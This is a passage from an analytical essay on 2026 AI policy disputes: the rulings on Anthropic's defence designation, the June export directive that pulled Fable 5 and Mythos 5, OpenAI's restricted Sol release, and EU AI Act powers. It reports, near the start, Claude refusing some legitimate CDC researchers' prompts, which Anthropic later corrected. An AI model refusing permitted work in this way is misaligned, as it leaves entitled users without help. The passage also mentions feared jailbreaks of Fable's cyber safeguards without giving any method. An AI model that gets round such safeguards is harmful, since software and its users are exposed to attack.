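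The two rulings are both right on the facts, though they can also seem to conflict. Lin found that Anthropic cannot interfere with a model once the department has it, while the appeals court was worried that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude. A model trained to be reluctant to do something will refuse without Anthropic intervening, so the missing "kill switch" settles only part of the government's concern. Claude had already refused some prompts from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency, in 2025. They were using the commercial version, and Anthropic then worked with the agency to correct the problem.

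The department tests each new Claude model before approving it, and can reject one that refuses too much. But no test covers everything that might happen in a war, so doubts about a supplier's restrictions are a fair reason to choose another supplier. They are a weaker reason to tell contractors not to use Claude, since the department could have required a different model only for systems where a refusal would endanger somebody.

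National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises defence contractors to treat the second designation as an active requirement and to check their work for indirect uses of Claude. The rest of the government may still buy from Anthropic. Lin's order protects the company from the wider ban but does not require any agency to buy from it.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the panel turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that covers every government contractor. Former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians support the request (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government opposed it on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit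 Rehearing Bid*).

Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. This is weak evidence without a count of the rehearing requests the court turned down. The government's argument that the case is unimportant is not very convincing, because the ruling could apply to any American supplier that attaches conditions to its product.

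### Nineteen days in June

The contract dispute began because the government wanted more access to Claude than Anthropic would give. In June, the government ordered the company to reduce other people's access.

That month Trump signed an executive order creating a framework for government reviews of leading AI systems. Officials would have up to 30 days before a system's release to look for dangers to national security. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that the order called participation voluntary, and that officials had not finished working out the framework by the end of the month. The limits on Anthropic's new models, however, were not voluntary.

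| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 for approved partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic disables them for everyone |
| 26 June | The government lets a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again. OpenAI announces GPT-5.6 Sol for customers the administration has approved |
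| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |

The directive covered foreign nationals anywhere, including people living in the United States and, according to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), Anthropic switched both models off for all customers to make sure it complied. Its older models stayed available.

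Anthropic had few quick alternatives to switching off Fable for Americans too. One account may belong to a company with hundreds of programmers from a dozen countries. If the company sells a product built on Fable, the model's users also include that product's customers, whose names or nationalities Anthropic may never learn. Anthropic could have asked its business customers to keep foreigners out, but it would have broken the directive whenever one of them failed.

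### Export law and a possible jailbreak

The Commerce Department relied on its power over exports. American rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country, which is why the directive applied to people in California as well as Canada. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, calls the directive the first known use of export control powers of this kind.

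Customers of Fable, however, receive only answers, and whether an answer is an export is at least debatable, as with the government's later rule on rented chips. The case for calling an answer an export is stronger if it contains a working exploit than if it tidies up a spreadsheet, but the directive covered every use.

The official reason was national security. According to Anthropic, officials were worried about a possible jailbreak that would get Fable to help with cyber tasks its safeguards normally block, such as finding flaws in software. Fable is Mythos with more safeguards, so an effective jailbreak would have undone much of the vetting. Anthropic replied that the problem was narrow and that the government had not provided detailed written support for its position.

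Security experts sharply criticized the action. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who now works for the AI security company Corridor, said almost nobody in his industry believed there was "any factual basis" for it. He had reviewed an analysis of research on Fable by Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud backer. He is well placed to judge, but outsiders can't check his conclusion against the government's evidence because the government published none.

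The worry was reasonable, given the progress Britain's AI Security Institute had made towards a universal jailbreak. It is harder to see why the remedy should depend on nationality. A jailbreak works as well for a criminal in Ohio as for one in Bucharest, and a hospital's security team in Toronto is no danger to anybody. The department may have chosen export controls, which work by excluding foreigners, because they were the quickest tool it had.

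The government allowed Mythos five days before Fable returned, even though Mythos has looser safeguards. During those five days, a power company could use the model to look for flaws, but a translator could not use it to translate. This order makes sense if officials trusted the vetting of customers more than Fable's classifiers.

### OpenAI's twenty customers

OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 Sol at the administration's request. Roughly 20 customers had approval at first, and OpenAI did not name them. OpenAI said the model was better at finding and repairing flaws than at carrying out attacks, and that it did not cross the company's risk threshold. The company cited uncertainty about a more capable model as a reason for the phased release, but said it did not want this kind of government approval to become "the long-term default".

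The process was voluntary, and OpenAI could in principle have refused the request. But the official making it could also issue an export directive, and any company in OpenAI's position would have considered that its main competitor had just lost two products for two weeks.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who has co-written a bipartisan bill to regulate AI, objected that the administration was deciding "company by company" who got the newest model, with no law, process or oversight. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, blamed Amodei for the scrutiny, saying he had come to Washington in April and in effect announced a cyber weapon. Sacks conceded there was some truth in the warning.

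Trahan's objection is the more important one. Anthropic's programme for security professionals also excludes people, but Anthropic publishes what applicants must show. A company that wanted to be the 21st customer for Sol had no published criteria to meet and no one to appeal to. The administration could favour firms it liked, or suppliers whose executives supported it, and nobody outside could tell. Lin's findings about how the same administration had treated Anthropic in February give a concrete reason to worry about this.

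The restriction lasted only a few weeks, and by August OpenAI was reporting test results for Sol with ordinary access. But a few weeks is a long time for a company to be without a model that a competitor among the 20 can use.

### What customers abroad lost

Project Glasswing's members outside the United States lost access to Mythos 5. Anthropic had admitted many of them only ten days before the directive. Ordinary customers lost access to the new Fable model, along with any products they had already built on it.

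Legion, a start-up that makes AI tools for lawyers, went to court on 23 June. SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders* reports that Legion's developers in Canada could no longer use the models and that the company argued the restriction was unlawful. In the same article, the lawyer Fiona Phillips says companies can plan their contracts around export controls on chips because these are generally known in advance, whereas the directive came with little notice.

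Fable returned on 1 July with a system for verifying nationality, according to SC Media UK. Such a system lets a provider serve Americans while a ban on foreigners is in force, so the next directive might not need to affect everyone. That is good for American customers but worse for foreign ones, because the government could shut them out with much less harm to American business.

Security managers advised each other to treat a rented model like any other outside supplier that might fail. A British bank could keep a second provider ready and test whether its software still works after the switch. This is sensible, but it would not have helped much with the newest models in June, since Anthropic and OpenAI are both American and both restricted their latest releases. A bank could also keep an open-weight model on its own computers. No foreign government can switch that off, and it may well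 be good enough for translation or customer service. But the bank would give up the ability it had wanted from Mythos, which was finding software flaws.

Governments have the same problem on a larger scale. At about that time, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was launching a programme called Cyber Shield to use the most advanced AI in national defence. If the programme depends on American models, the US Commerce Department could interrupt it with a letter, and Britain would have no formal say in the decision. Britain could pay for access in advance, ask for assurances or develop its own model. Only developing its own model would remove the dependence, and that would be by far the most expensive option.

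### Europe's powers and the White House accord

The European Union regulates providers but mostly lets them choose their customers. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document their models, inform the companies that build on them and follow copyright rules. Developers of the largest models must also test for serious risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a level GPT-4 passed in 2023, according to outside estimates.

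Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue in the previous year, or €15 million if that is more. For Anthropic, a fine in 2026 could reach about $138 million, based on its 2025 revenue of $4.59 billion. In 2027 the maximum will be at least about $1 billion, because the company took in $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

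A Commission order to withdraw a model could disrupt customers as much as the June directive did. But a published law sets out the grounds for such an order, and the developer has a right to be heard before a fine and can appeal to the EU's courts. Those protections take time. The Commission fined X, Elon Musk's social network, under the Digital Services Act about two years after opening its case. At that pace, a developer investigated in August 2026 would not be fined until 2028, so it is too early to judge the new powers by their fines.

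The slow procedure would be a weakness if a model had a dangerous jailbreak. The US government got both of Anthropic's models offline on the day of its directive, and if its fears had been well founded, that speed would have been valuable.

The AI Act would not have settled the dispute over Claude's military uses, because it exempts systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes. It also gives Europeans no right to rent AI systems. Although the Commission can remove an American model from Europe, it cannot restore access to one that the US government has withheld.

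The American counterpart is much looser. On 29 September, four days after the appeals court ruled against it, Anthropic signed an accord with Trump, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) describes commitments to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Good auditors could find problems that the Commission would miss from Brussels. But the accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company that ignores its auditor risks embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure.

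Courts and agencies therefore have nothing in the accord to enforce. The American measures that took effect in 2026 came from export and procurement laws, which Congress wrote mainly with foreign adversaries in mind. Under those laws, the government cut off customers' access to two models for two weeks or more, and it still keeps Claude out of Defense Department work.
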